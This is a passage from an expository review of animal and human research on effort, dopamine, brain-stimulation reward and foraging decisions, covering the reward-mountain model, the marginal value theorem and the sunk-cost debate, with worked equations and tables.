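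More presses also take more time, so the rats might have been reacting to the wait rather than the effort. Mingote, Weber and colleagues (2005), in *Ratio and time requirements on operant schedules*, tested the two separately. They trained 96 rats to wait for an unpredictable period, averaging either 60 or 120 seconds, after which the rats had to press either once or ten times for food. They then injected the toxin into the accumbens of 60 rats and a harmless solution into the rest. They included 44 depleted rats, which had lost more than 90% of their accumbens dopamine, and 35 controls in the analysis.

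In the first week after surgery, the depleted rats pressed significantly less when food took ten presses, but not when it took one. Doubling the wait did not change the size of the effect. With the 60-second wait, depletion reduced pellets earned by about 15% in the ten-press group and 4% in the one-press group. By the second week, the rats had recovered enough that the effect was no longer significant.

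The drop in pressing could partly reflect a problem with movement. Presses made less than a second after the previous one accounted for 85% to 91% of the drop. Depleted rats also took more pauses of over 20 seconds on every schedule, including those that required only one press, so they had more trouble getting going even when little work was required.

Mingote and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that kept the amount of food per press constant. Rats made 50 presses for one pellet, 100 for two, 200 for four or 300 for six. Depletion slowed pressing at 50 but severely disrupted it at 200 and 300. The simplest model of effort costs doesn't easily explain this difference. If a pellet is worth v and each press subtracts c, then six pellets for 300 presses are worth 6v − 300c, which is six times v − 50c, the value of one pellet for 50 presses. Any change in v or c that makes one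 option not worth the effort therefore makes both not worth it. The rats seem to have had particular trouble with long stretches of work before any food arrived. Fatigue could also explain the result, or the sixth pellet could be worth less than the first.

### Wanting food and liking it

Salamone interprets the shift as greater sensitivity to effort. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson instead explain it by distinguishing liking from wanting. Liking is the pleasure of a reward when it comes, while wanting, or incentive salience, is the pull that the reward and its cues exert beforehand. In their theory dopamine drives wanting, so a depleted rat should enjoy sugar as much as ever but do less to get it.

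Researchers estimate how much a rat likes a taste from its mouth and tongue movements, since rats tend to lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Salamone reports that depleting dopamine in the nucleus accumbens leaves the response to sugar intact. Rats with much more widespread dopamine loss stop feeding themselves, but they swallow food placed in their mouths and still show signs of enjoying it. Such a rat would fail any test of persistence for food, even one that only required walking across the cage.

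The two interpretations are hard to tell apart. *Putting desire on a budget* notes that a rise in the pull of rewards and a fall in sensitivity to costs would both raise a rat's breakpoint. The same problem affects the maze. Suppose each pellet is worth 1 to a rat and the barrier costs 1.5. The table gives the net value of each arm, with the four-pellet arm first:

| Maze | Healthy rat | Effort counts double | Rewards count half |
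|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier before 4 pellets, 2 in the open | 2.5 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 or 1 |
| No barrier, 4 pellets or 2 | 4 or 2 | 4 or 2 | 2 or 1 |
| Barrier before 4 pellets, other arm empty | 2.5 or 0 | 1 or 0 | 0.5 or 0 |
| Barriers before both 4 and 2 pellets | 2.5 or 0.5 | 1 or −1 | 0.5 or −0.5 |

The last two columns always favour the same arm, because every number in the third column is twice the corresponding number in the fourth. Choices in these mazes therefore can't show whether rewards now count for less to the rat or effort counts for more. Salamone's controls can't show this either, though they do rule out loss of appetite and inability to climb.

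Pre-feeding rats reduces both their lever pressing and their chow intake. This is evidence against the idea that dopamine depletion reduces appetite, but it doesn't rule out Berridge's theory that depletion weakens wanting. A full rat has less use for more food, whereas a rat with weaker wanting may still want food enough to eat what is in front of it.

### The price of time

A third explanation concerns how fast an animal should work. In *Tonic dopamine* (2007), Yael Niv and colleagues propose that the background level of dopamine tracks the average rate of reward in the animal's surroundings. When that rate is high, the animal misses more reward with each second of delay, so it should work faster.

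In a simple version of the model, a press made t seconds after the last one takes k/t in effort, since faster movements are harder, and forgoes Rt in reward, where k is a constant and R is the average reward rate. The sum of the two is smallest when t = √(k/R). If losing dopamine cuts a rat's estimate of R to a quarter, the best gap between presses doubles.

This slowing alone could make the deficit grow with the ratio, even if the rat dislikes long ratios no more than before. Suppose a rat normally presses every half second and takes five seconds to collect and eat a pellet. If the time between presses doubles, a pellet that requires one press takes 6 seconds instead of 5.5, so the rate at which the rat earns pellets falls by 8%. A pellet that requires 64 presses takes 69 seconds instead of 37, so the rate falls by 46%.

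The model explains the switch to chow less well. At the best speed, the combined effort and lost time per press come to 2√(kR), so cutting R to a quarter halves the total. A rat that thinks it lives in a poor environment should press slowly but has, if anything, less reason to abandon the lever. Westbrook, Frank and Cools (2021), in *A mosaic of cost-benefit control over cortico-striatal circuitry*, suggest that dopamine may signal the opportunity cost of time, which could push people to leave demanding tasks when their surroundings are rich. If so, low dopamine should also make quitting less urgent.

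Alternatively, dopamine loss may make rats less tolerant of delay, since climbing a barrier or pressing a lever takes longer than eating free food. Some drug studies support this. According to *Impulsive actions and choices in laboratory animals and humans*, 0.1 mg/kg of haloperidol, the dose that shifted Salamone's rats to chow, also made rats less likely to wait for a larger reward in one experiment, and 0.2 mg/kg affected choices about both delay and effort in another. But delay can't be the whole explanation. Salamone and colleagues describe an experiment in which the dopamine blocker flupenthixol reduced choice of a high-effort lever independently of any effect of delay. Depleted rats also slow down on a five-press schedule that gives them a pellet about every eight seconds, while Mingote's depleted rats, which needed only one press but had to wait a minute or two, pressed nearly as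 much as controls.

### What dopamine cells respond to

Brain recordings may help answer questions that the animals' choices can't. If dopamine represented the overall worth of an option, its release should rise when food takes less effort to get, as well as when there is more of it. Walton and Bouret (2019), in *What Is the Relationship between Dopamine and Effort?*, review experiments that tested this in rats and monkeys.

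In one experiment, rats could always choose an option that took 16 presses for one pellet. The alternative offered either a larger reward, at four pellets for 16 presses, or less work, at one pellet for two presses. The experimenters chose these two improvements to have about the same effect on the rats' preferences. When a cue signaled the larger reward, dopamine release in the accumbens rose reliably. The cue for the easier option produced a much smaller rise, which disappeared with long training even though the rats still strongly preferred that option. In a companion experiment, the larger reward took so many presses that rats usually rejected it, but its cue still released more dopamine on average than the cue for the option they preferred.

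Recordings from monkeys are consistent with this. In one study, 47% of dopamine cells responded to the size of the coming reward and 13% to the effort required. Those monkeys often cared little about the effort, which could explain the gap. But in a later study, reward and effort had similar influence on the animals' willingness to work, and dopamine cells were still more sensitive to reward.

Walton and Bouret conclude that dopamine mainly signals future reward and helps an animal decide whether to act on an opportunity. This fits the last column of the table better than the one before it. They note that depleting accumbens dopamine has little effect on choices between options that differ in the force required, although it affects choices about barriers and repeated presses. A general increase in sensitivity to effort should affect all three kinds of choice.

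The recordings don't settle the matter, because they capture bursts lasting about a second, whereas a lesion removes both the bursts and the slower background level for days. A signal could also be necessary for overcoming effort even if it carries little information about how much effort is required.

### Drugs and patients

Studies of people can vary money and effort separately. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* (2026) describes the most common task, in which a person chooses between an easy option and a hard one. The easy option is 30 button presses in seven seconds with the index finger of the preferred hand, for $1.00. The hard option is 100 presses in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for between $1.24 and $4.30. Before choosing, the person knows whether the chance of being paid is 12%, 50% or 88%. At the top prize, the hard option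 is worth $2.90 more on average than the easy one when the chance is 88%, but only $0.40 more when it is 12%. Someone who rarely chooses the hard option could therefore care little about money, find the presses tiring or be pessimistic about the odds.

People who report little pleasure or interest choose the hard option less often. But in one test, people with high and low scores for this problem did not differ in how hard they pushed a joystick. Salamone and colleagues report that amphetamine, which raises dopamine, made healthy volunteers choose the hard option more often. They also cite evidence that effort choices are altered in depression, schizophrenia and Parkinson's disease, in which dopamine cells die.

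Studies that separate reward from effort have mostly found that dopamine affects the response to reward. Walton and Bouret cite two such studies in people, including one of patients with parkinsonism caused by the drug methcathinone. A third study, of Parkinson's patients, found that dopamine helped people learn to get larger rewards but not to avoid effort. For mental work, Westbrook and colleagues take an intermediate position, arguing that dopamine makes people more sensitive to benefits relative to costs. In rats, blocking dopamine changed choices about physical effort but not mental effort, so results for one may not apply to the other. Le Heron (2025) cautions that in Parkinson's disease, executive functions such as planning may alter how apathy and dopamine relate to decisions.

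### The rats that overate

Rats with depleted dopamine eat about as much free food as before but work less for food. In an older experiment, reported in *Decreased "Hunger" but Increased Food Intake Resulting from Hypothalamic Lesions*, Neal Miller, Clark Bailey and James Stevenson (1950) damaged part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain that helps to regulate eating. The rats ate more than healthy rats when food was freely available, and they grew fat. But they pressed a lever for food less often and were more easily deterred by a weighted lid or a bitter taste.

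A natural explanation is that the damage interfered with the signals that end a meal. How much a rat eats depends partly on when it feels full, but how hard it works for the first bite depends on how much it already wants food. A rat that is slow to feel full could therefore overeat without ever being very hungry. Other possible explanations are that a fat rat has more weight to move and more energy in reserve. In 1973 the psychologist Devendra Singh reported that training rats before the operation removed much of their reluctance to work, so part of the effect may have come from difficulty learning the task.

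Measured by work alone, three very different animals look alike:

| Rats | Work for food | Free food eaten |
|---|---|---|
| Fed beforehand | Less | Less |
| Depleted accumbens dopamine | Less | About the same |
| Damaged hypothalamus | Less | More |

A persistence score would rate all three as having a weak goal of getting food, which seems right only for the first. Dividing work by intake to correct for appetite would make this worse, because the overeating rats would get an especially low score for being slow to feel full. Presses and mouthfuls have different causes, and no single number calculated from presses can show which cause has changed.

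The score also depends on what else is available, even in a healthy rat. Salamone and colleagues put free chow in the chamber with eight undrugged rats that were used to working on a progressive ratio. The rats pressed the lever significantly less, though the pellets, the lever and their brains were unchanged. They started each session at the lever, worked until the next pellet took too many presses, and then ate chow. Their breakpoints fell even though they were still trying to get food.

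## Rats working for brain stimulation at different prices

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats will work for pulses of electrical current to certain parts of the brain. Rats don't get full on this stimulation as they do on food, and an experimenter can set its strength precisely but has only rough control over how good a food pellet is. Peter Shizgal's group at Concordia University in Montreal used these advantages in what is probably the most thorough attempt to separate the strength of a reward from the work required to get it and from the animal's capacity to do that work.

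The usual target is the medial forebrain bundle, a tract of nerve fibres that runs through the hypothalamus. The strength of the reward depends on the total firing that the current produces. According to *The effect of probability discounting on reward seeking*, a rat will choose a few fibres firing fast as often as many firing slowly. Experimenters can therefore strengthen the reward by sending more pulses per second.

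### Why counting presses isn't enough

Early researchers counted how often a rat pressed a lever for stimulation of one fixed strength. Hernandez, Breton and colleagues (2010), in *At What Stage of Neural Processing Does Cocaine Act*, use an imaginary lever with a heavy counterweight to explain why this count is hard to interpret. At 40 pulses per second, a drug could make the rat press much more often, either because the stimulation has become more effective or because the lever seems easier to press. The same drug has a much smaller effect at 70 pulses per second and none at 100, where the rat is already pressing as much as it can.

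In 1974 Edmonds and Gallistel helped introduce a better method, the curve-shift method. The experimenter measures performance at many strengths of stimulation and plots the results, which form an S-shaped curve. If a drug makes the stimulation more rewarding, the rat does the same amount of work for weaker stimulation, so the curve moves sideways. If the drug makes the rat clumsy or sleepy, the top of the curve drops, because even the strongest stimulation can't get the rat back to its old speed.

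This separates reward from capacity fairly well, but not from cost, because the curve also moves sideways when experimenters make the lever harder to press or require more time per reward.

### Adding a price

In *The Reinforcement Mountain*, Arvanitogiannis and Shizgal (2008) varied the cost of the stimulation as well as its strength. Their rats worked on a schedule with unpredictable waits, but later experiments set an exact price, which is the total time the rat must hold the lever down to earn one train of pulses. The clock stops when the rat lets go and resumes when it returns. The experimenters record the share of available time the rat spends working. Because the rat only has to hold the lever, moving its paw slowly doesn't put it at a disadvantage.

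The model has three steps. The first converts pulse frequency, F, into the intensity of the reward:

R = R_max · F^g / (F^g + F_hm^g).

R_max is the greatest intensity the stimulation can produce, F_hm is the frequency that produces half that intensity, and g sets how steeply intensity rises with frequency. Intensity levels off at high frequencies even though the stimulated neurons keep firing faster. Gallistel's group had already found this levelling off with a different method, in which rats divided their time between two sources of stimulation.

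The second step divides intensity by the price P and by E, the effort that holding the lever seems to take. This gives the payoff from working, U = R/(PE). The third step compares U with U₀, the payoff from everything else the rat could do in the box, such as grooming, resting or exploring:

T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) · U^a / (U^a + U₀^a).

T is the share of time spent working, T_min and T_max are its lowest and highest values, and a sets how sharply the rat switches between work and leisure. Combining the three steps gives the equation that researchers fit to the data:

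T = T_min + (T_max − T_min) · f^a / (f^a + (P/P_e)^a),

where f = F^g/(F^g + F_hm^g) and P_e = R_max/(E·U₀). P_e is the price at which T falls halfway between its limits when the stimulation is as rewarding as it can be.

T, plotted against frequency and price, forms a surface that the group calls the reward mountain. The surface is high where stimulation is strong and its price is low, and it falls as stimulation weakens or the price rises. A change in F_hm shifts the surface along the frequency axis. In the model, this shift can come only from something that acts before the brain has computed the reward's intensity, such as a lesion that kills some of the stimulated neurons. A change in P_e shifts the surface along the price axis, and can come from changes in R_max, effort or the appeal of other activities. A change in T_max alters the surface's height, so a loss of capacity should appear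 as a change in height.

Hernandez and colleagues describe changes in F_hm as changes in sensitivity and changes in R_max as changes in gain. They illustrate the difference with someone choosing a restaurant after a day of hiking without food. If hunger doubles the gain, every meal becomes twice as attractive, and the best restaurant keeps its lead. If hunger increases sensitivity, an ordinary local restaurant becomes much more attractive, while the best one becomes only slightly more so. People would describe both as wanting food more, so "goal strength" could refer to either. Hernandez and colleagues knew of no experiment on food that had distinguished the two.

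### How a single slice misleads

Suppose that a rat has an F_hm of 90 pulses per second and a P_e of 20 seconds, with g = 2 and a = 3, and that T can range from 0 to 100%. One drug doubles P_e to 40 seconds. Another cuts F_hm to 60 pulses per second. The model predicts these shares of time spent working:

| Pulses per second | Price (seconds) | No drug | P_e doubled | F_hm cut by a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
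| 30 | 4 | 11% | 50% | 50% |
| 45 | 4 | 50% | 89% | 85% |
| 90 | 4 | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| 300 | 40 | 9% | 44% | 10% |

If an experimenter varied only the frequency, at a price of 4 seconds, the two drugs would produce nearly the same curve. With either drug, the frequency at which the rat works half the time falls from 45 to 30, and the two curves never differ by more than four percentage points. In the last row, the stimulation is so strong that lowering F_hm can hardly make it more rewarding, so only the first drug makes much difference.

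Varying only the price can also mislead. With stimulation fixed at 45 pulses per second, the price at which the rat works half the time rises from 4 seconds to 8 with the first drug and to 7.2 with the second. Progressive-ratio breakpoints have the same weakness, because the experimenter raises the work requirement without varying the reward. Testing the price with very strong stimulation would solve the problem, but the experimenter has to vary the frequency to find out how strong the stimulation must be.

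Hernandez and colleagues found a real example of this in one of their rats, Rat 8. Cocaine moved its frequency curve to the left at a price of 4 seconds, which earlier researchers would have taken as greater sensitivity. Raising the price to 10 seconds moved the curve back. That alone doesn't show which kind of change cocaine caused, because in the example a price of 8 seconds would return the midpoint to 45 pulses per second with the first drug and to 49 with the second. But Rat 8 also kept working at higher prices when the stimulation was very strong, at 400 pulses per second, and the surface fitted to all its data moved mainly along the price axis.

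### Cocaine and other dopamine drugs

Hernandez and colleagues compared days when seven rats received a steady infusion of cocaine with days when they received salt water. P_e rose in every rat, by a factor of two to four, with an average increase of 0.38 log10 units (about 2.4-fold). F_hm fell by an average of only 0.08 log10 units (about 17%). The fall was not reliable in three rats, and in a fourth it was marginal and did not hold up when the researchers presented frequencies and prices in random order. But in two others, F_hm fell by about a third.

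The researchers conclude that earlier studies had largely misread a greater willingness to work as greater sensitivity. The evidence is strong, since all seven rats shifted the same way and the fitted surfaces matched the data closely.

Cocaine also made some rats spend much more time working for stimulation that was normally too weak to be worth it. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the withdrawal of the lever, which had often accompanied strong stimulation, had become rewarding in itself. This effect disappeared when the rats had to do more work for each stimulation.

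Drugs that act more selectively on dopamine gave similar results in the group's earlier work, summarised in *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* (Trujillo-Pisanty, Conover and colleagues, 2020). GBR-12909, which blocks the reabsorption of dopamine and so increases its effect, moved the surface towards higher prices. Pimozide, which blocks dopamine receptors, moved it towards lower prices. Neither drug moved the surface reliably along the frequency axis in any rat. Across four studies of drugs that alter dopamine signalling, including the cocaine study, 27 of 32 cases showed no such shift.

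These findings fit Salamone's view that dopamine affects how much effort counts, but they fit a change in the maximum reward equally well.

### Light instead of current

For about forty years, the leading theory held that electrical stimulation is rewarding because the stimulated fibres excite dopamine neurons. To test this, Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues made the dopamine neurons of seven rats sensitive to light, let the rats work for flashes delivered through an optical fibre, and measured the surface with and without GBR-12909.

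This time the surface moved along both axes. F_hm fell by 25% to 69% in six rats and rose by about 22% in the seventh, while P_e rose in all seven, by 15% to 119%. The researchers think the drug makes each burst of dopamine larger, so fewer flashes produce the same reward. The drug also raises the background level of dopamine, which could explain the shift along the price axis.

If electrical stimulation worked only through the same dopamine neurons, GBR-12909 should have lowered F_hm there too. The researchers therefore propose that much of the electrical reward signal bypasses the dopamine neurons and joins their signal later. Their simulations show that this arrangement can reproduce both sets of results. The comparison is imperfect because the light trains lasted one second and the electrical ones half a second. The researchers also had to correct their estimates because the dopamine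 neurons didn't fire at every flash, although this correction couldn't create a shift where there was none.

A breakpoint would probably have risen in both experiments, so it would have missed the difference that led the researchers to question the theory.

### When the axes don't separate cleanly

Breton, Mullett and colleagues (2013) tested the model in *Validation and extension of the reward-mountain model* by lengthening the trains of electrical pulses from a quarter of a second to one second. A longer train gives the brain more time to add up the signal, so a lower frequency (F_hm) should be enough, but the price that rats will accept for the best stimulation (P_e) shouldn't change. F_hm fell in all six rats, as predicted, but P_e rose in three.

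Breton and colleagues suggest that the electrodes in those three rats excited two groups of neurons, each with its own way of adding up pulses. With short trains, one group would have had to fire faster than its limit of about 340 times per second to contribute much reward, so the maximum reward was lower. If they are right, a change on the input side can sometimes move the surface along the price axis, and a shift in price is weaker evidence about its cause than the basic model implies. Stronger currents need lower frequencies, so using them should reduce the risk of such a shift.

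The same experiment shows how the surface can separate reward from capacity. T_max fell in every rat with the longer trains, usually by less than 10% but by 27% in one. The longer trains tended to cause more disruptive movements, which probably interfered with holding the lever. An observer who measured work only at the strongest stimulation would have wrongly concluded that the longer trains were less rewarding. They were at least as rewarding and needed fewer pulses per second.

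### What the price axis still mixes together

P_e depends on R_max, E and U₀ only through the fraction R_max/(E·U₀). Doubling the maximum reward, halving the apparent effort or halving the appeal of everything else would each double P_e and produce the same surface. The method therefore removes input sensitivity from the comparison, but it still measures only a ratio of value to cost, much like V/c in the model of when to stop.

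Hernandez and colleagues also consider whether cocaine might change how the rat perceives time or how likely it thinks a reward is. They dismiss the second possibility as far-fetched, because every completed hold earned stimulation and a rat without cocaine would have had to underestimate its chances by half or more. They also doubt that cocaine worked only by making other activities less attractive, since it nearly quadrupled P_e in one rat and raised it at least tenfold in pilot tests at higher doses. If that were its only effect, a tenfold rise would require grooming and resting to lose nine-tenths of their appeal, which seems unlikely, though the surface can't rule it out.

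Comparing individual rats is even harder. Without the drug, the rats working for light had P_e values from about 5 seconds to more than 50. Trujillo-Pisanty and colleagues interpret this as a difference in how rewarding the light could be, assuming that effort and the alternatives mattered about equally to every rat. But a rat that particularly liked resting would also have a low P_e. A weak rat might too, because effort probably feels much greater as an animal approaches its physical limit. Some differences in capacity could therefore lower P_e without lowering T_max.

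The researchers doubt that behaviour alone can separate these causes. They suggest finding the brain circuits that carry reward intensity, effort and the value of other activities, and recording from each.

### The data it takes

Even this partial separation takes a lot of testing. In the train-length experiment, each rat completed eight full surveys of both surfaces after its performance had settled. Each survey included 84 test trials and took three or four sessions of up to four hours each. The researchers also placed a very good offer before each test trial and a very poor one after it, to check that the rat's behaviour was stable. Including these, each rat completed about 2,000 trials.

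Rats also don't experience prices exactly as the experimenter sets them. The formula that Breton and colleagues use to convert the set price into the perceived price implies that cutting the set price from 2 seconds to 1 lowers the perceived price by only about 17%. *Valuation of opportunity costs by rats working for rewarding electrical brain stimulation* used nine sets of frequencies and prices to compare several versions of this conversion. Repeated testing at one price creates another problem, because rats come to largely ignore the price until the experimenter starts to vary it unpredictably.

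Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a similar method could work for natural rewards, with the experimenter varying the concentration of a sugar solution instead of the pulse frequency. The rat would have to stay about equally hungry through hundreds of trials. The mink faced doors of different weights but always the same pool, so an experimenter would also need a way to make swimming better or worse in small steps, up to a point where further improvement no longer mattered to the animal.

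## Foragers leaving a patch that still has food

Shizgal's group could not observe U₀, the value of everything else a rat might do in its box. A biologist studying foraging can sometimes calculate the equivalent. A bird eating berries from a bush finds fewer with each passing minute, and its main alternative is to fly to another bush. If the bushes are much alike and the biologist knows how long the flight takes, the rate at which the bird finds berries can be used to calculate the value of both staying and leaving.

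In 1976 the biologist Eric Charnov used this idea to work out when a forager should leave a patch of food. His result, the marginal value theorem, implies that a forager should leave while the patch still has food, and that in the simplest case the best time to leave doesn't depend on how hungry the forager is.

### When to leave

Suppose all patches are alike. A forager that has spent t minutes in a patch has gained an amount of food g(t), which rises more and more slowly as the patch runs out. Travelling to the next patch takes τ minutes. Each round of travelling and feeding therefore lasts t + τ minutes, and the forager's long-run rate of gain is

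R(t) = g(t)/(t + τ).

The best t is the one that makes R as large as possible. Differentiating gives

R′(t) = [g′(t)(t + τ) − g(t)]/(t + τ)².

The expression in square brackets starts out positive, because the forager has gained nothing yet and food is coming in fast. It then falls steadily, because its own slope is g″(t)(t + τ), and g″ is negative when gains are slowing down. R therefore climbs to a single peak and declines. At the peak the bracket is zero, so

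g′(t) = g(t)/(t + τ).

The left side is the rate at which the forager is finding food now. The right side is its average rate over the whole round, including the journey. The forager does best to stay while the current rate is above the average and leave when the two are equal, because each extra minute after that brings in less food than it could average by moving on.

For example, let each patch hold 10 units of food, with g(t) = 10(1 − e^(−t/5)). Food comes in at 2e^(−t/5) units per minute, and the condition simplifies to e^(t/5) = 1 + (t + τ)/5. Solving it numerically for a short and a long journey gives:

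| Travel time (minutes) | Time in patch (minutes) | Food left behind | Rate of gain on leaving (units per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 9.7 | 1.4 | 0.29 |

The food and the appetite are the same in both rows, and the second forager stays longer only because the next patch is farther away. An observer who took time in the patch as a sign of goal strength would wrongly conclude that the second forager was about 70% keener on food.

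If the forager becomes twice as hungry, so that every unit of food in this patch and the next is worth twice as much to it, both sides of the condition double. The forager should therefore leave at the same moment as before.

### Tests in monkeys and people

Hayden, Pearson and Platt (2011), in *Neuronal basis of sequential foraging decisions in a patchy environment*, gave rhesus monkeys a version of this problem on a screen. A monkey could stay in the current "patch" for a squirt of juice that shrank each time, or leave and wait for a new patch. The height of a grey bar showed how long the wait would be, from 0.5 to 10.5 seconds. Leaving took only time, since the monkeys didn't have to go anywhere.

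The monkeys behaved broadly as the theorem predicts, accepting smaller squirts when the wait was longer. Hayden and colleagues also recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. According to the review *Foraging optimally in social neuroscience*, the neurons fired faster the longer a monkey stayed in a patch, and the monkey left earliest when their firing rose most quickly. When the next patch was farther away, firing rose more slowly and reached a higher level before the monkey left. Recordings like these may show how an animal weighs its alternatives, which researchers cannot tell just from when it leaves.

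Tests in people often use apple trees on a screen. Each harvest from a tree yields fewer apples than the one before, and walking to a new tree takes time. *Disentangling the roles of dopamine and noradrenaline in the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* states the theorem for this case as a rule to leave when κr < ρh. Here r is the last harvest, κ is the fraction of it that the next harvest will yield, ρ is the average number of apples per second in the orchard, and h is the time a harvest takes. For example, if the last harvest gave 6 apples and κ is 0.9, a person can expect 5.4 apples from another harvest. If a harvest takes 3 seconds and the orchard averages 2 apples per second, that time is worth 6 apples, so the person should leave.

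Constantino and Daw (2015), in *Learning the opportunity cost of time in a patch-foraging task*, changed the value of people's time between blocks of trials, and people adjusted how long they stayed in each patch. A rule that tracks the average rate of reward fitted people's choices better than temporal-difference learning, a standard model in which a learner estimates the discounted future reward from each choice.

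Zalabak et al. (2026) point out that the patches in most experiments share the same statistics, so one stable threshold works for all of them. In such an experiment, a person who always left a tree at 6 apples could match the theorem without considering the alternatives, which is why the changes between blocks were important.

*Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints* (Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2025) extends the work to foraging with limited time, which changes when it is best to leave. Someone with four minutes left and a five-minute walk to the next tree should stay, however few apples remain.

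*Dissociating the relationship between time perception and decisions to delay gratification* cites evidence that seals and even plants behave as the theorem predicts. A plant can do this by growing more root where the soil is rich, without wanting anything the way a monkey wants juice. Good timing is therefore weak evidence of a goal in the psychological sense.

### Why foragers stay too long

Animals and people tend to adjust in the right direction when patches are richer or journeys are longer, but they often stay longer than is optimal under the theorem. The rats with a reset lever made a similar mistake. The extra time could mean that they wanted the food badly, but researchers have proposed several other explanations.

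One explanation for overstaying is that foragers can't time their exits precisely. *Foraging Under Uncertainty Follows the Marginal Value Theorem with Bayesian Updating* mentions the idea that overstaying compensates for this variability. In the example with a five-minute journey, leaving three minutes late reduces the rate of gain by about 5%, compared with about 14% for leaving three minutes early. A forager that is equally likely to leave three minutes before or after the time it aims for therefore does best by aiming for 7.0 minutes, instead of the 5.7 that would be best with perfect timing. An observer would see it overstay by more than a minute on average.

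Uncertainty about the patch could also make a forager leave late. A forager that doesn't know how quickly the food is running out has to estimate it from what it finds and what it expected to find. When the food runs out fast, that estimate may lag behind the decline.

Impatience is another possible explanation. The next mouthful in the current patch comes soon, while food elsewhere requires a journey. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* found that rats favoured immediate rewards to a similar degree when foraging and when choosing between a reward now and another later. A reviewer of the paper, drawing on work published in 2013, suggested instead that animals fail to learn about delays that follow a reward. A rat that ignores the pause after each mouthful would overestimate how fast the patch yields food.

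None of these explanations covers every case, because foragers sometimes leave too early. In *Reward Maximization Assessed Using a Sequential Patch Depletion Task*, rats stayed too long when the delay between patches was short but left too early when it was long. Impatience should, if anything, make them overstay more when the delay is long. The rats may have adjusted too little to the change in delay. In the worked example, a forager that treated every journey as taking 12.5 minutes would stay for 8.2 minutes in both habitats, which is too long for the short journey and too short for the long one.

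### Waiting because of time already spent

A forager following the theorem uses the time it has already spent in a patch only to estimate how much food is left. People, however, often consider what they have already spent, as when someone sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive. Economists call such unrecoverable spending a sunk cost and usually think it should not influence the decision.

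In 2018 the neuroscientists Brian Sweis, Mark Thomas and David Redish reported that mice, rats and people all make this mistake. The rodents, 32 mice and 10 rats according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Mice and men struggle to abandon their best laid plans*, ran a circuit called Restaurant Row, with four feeding sites that each served a different flavour. At each site, the pitch of a tone told the animal how long it would have to wait for food, from 1 to 30 seconds. The animal could skip the offer, or enter a waiting area and start the countdown. It could quit during the countdown, but then it lost the food. People did a similar task with short videos and a download bar. Sessions had a fixed length, so waiting for one reward left less time for others.

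An animal has good reason to become less likely to quit as the countdown runs, because the food is getting closer. The experimenters therefore compared moments with the same time left. For example, a rat might have 10 seconds left after waiting 5 seconds of a 15-second offer, or after waiting 15 seconds of a 25-second offer. A rat that ignored the time it had already waited should be equally likely to quit in both cases. In all three species, subjects that had waited longer were less likely to quit.

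Time spent deciding whether to accept an offer had no such effect, although it used up the session just as fast. The experimenters concluded that sunk costs affect an animal's choices only after it has committed.

### A rational agent that looks the same

In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2022) argue that the comparison doesn't show an effect of sunk costs. They imagine an economist who queues for coffee on some mornings and not others. If she has stood in line for a long time, she probably particularly wanted coffee that morning. She is therefore more likely to stay to the end, even if she ignores the time she has lost.

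In their model, the agent starts each trial with a willingness to wait, W, measured in seconds and equal to its usual threshold plus random noise. It accepts an offer only if W is greater than the delay. W then drifts up or down at random each second, and the agent quits if W falls below the time remaining. Time already spent waiting does not increase W.

Ott and colleagues set the usual threshold at 18 seconds and the standard deviation of the starting noise at 5. With these values, an agent accepts about 73% of 15-second offers and only about 8% of 25-second offers. On accepted trials, W starts at an average of about 20 seconds for the shorter offer and 27 for the longer one. With 10 seconds left, the agent quits in either case if W is below 10, but W has much further to fall when the offer was 25 seconds. Drift adds to the difference, because trials on which W drifts downwards tend to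 end early and drop out of the comparison. In simulations, the model reproduced the pattern that Sweis's group had taken as a sign of sunk costs.

Redish, Abram and colleagues (2022), in *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions*, reply that the model has sunk cost sensitivity built in. They simulated an agent that accepts every offer, which should remove the selection of keen agents at the start. The pattern remained and may even have grown stronger. They attribute it to the model letting W drift upward without limit and lowering the level of W at which the agent quits as it waits.

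This part of the reply isn't convincing. The agent's threshold for quitting is the time remaining, so with 10 seconds to go it is 10, however long the agent has waited. The simulation also leaves the other form of selection in place. Agents with low willingness now enter the waiting area and quit there, so those still waiting later are again the more willing ones. Redish and colleagues tracked selection only by W's starting value, whereas Ott and colleagues had also described selection through drift. Redish and colleagues also apply "sensitivity to sunk costs" to any decision process that depends on time spent, while Ott and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the time already spent itself makes the agent more willing to stay.

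Redish and colleagues make a stronger case by comparing the model with individual animals. They estimated the starting noise from how sharply each animal separated the offers it took from those it skipped, then checked whether the model could produce both that animal's sunk-cost pattern and its tendency to quit at the start of a wait. Across 208 mice and 46 rats, it couldn't match both. This counts against the simple model, but a different model of fluctuating motivation might fit better. Ott and colleagues also never claimed that their model explained all the behaviour.

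Most of the other evidence fits either view. The pattern appears mainly when the time remaining is longer than the animal would normally accept, but Ott and colleagues' model produces that too. In *Change-of-mind neuroeconomic decision-making is modulated by LINC00473 in medial prefrontal cortex*, mice showed the pattern when offers ranged up to 30 seconds but not when they stopped at 15. Perhaps the stakes were too low for sunk costs to matter, or the mice took nearly all the short offers, which would leave little room for selection.

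*Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports that the sunk-cost effect in people depends on attention to the wait and disappeared when another task distracted them. Ott and colleagues answer that the distracted people hardly ever quit, so their goal may have changed to doing well on the other task. Rare quitting is a wider problem with the human evidence. In related tasks described in *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, only 62 of 296 people ever quit after committing to an offer.

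Evidence from other tasks doesn't settle the matter either. *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task* found that monkeys tracking a target with a joystick were more likely to finish a trial the longer they had kept at it. This finding is open to the same objection. For mental effort, Bogdanov et al. (2026) note that a series of direct replications failed to reproduce an earlier sunk-cost effect.

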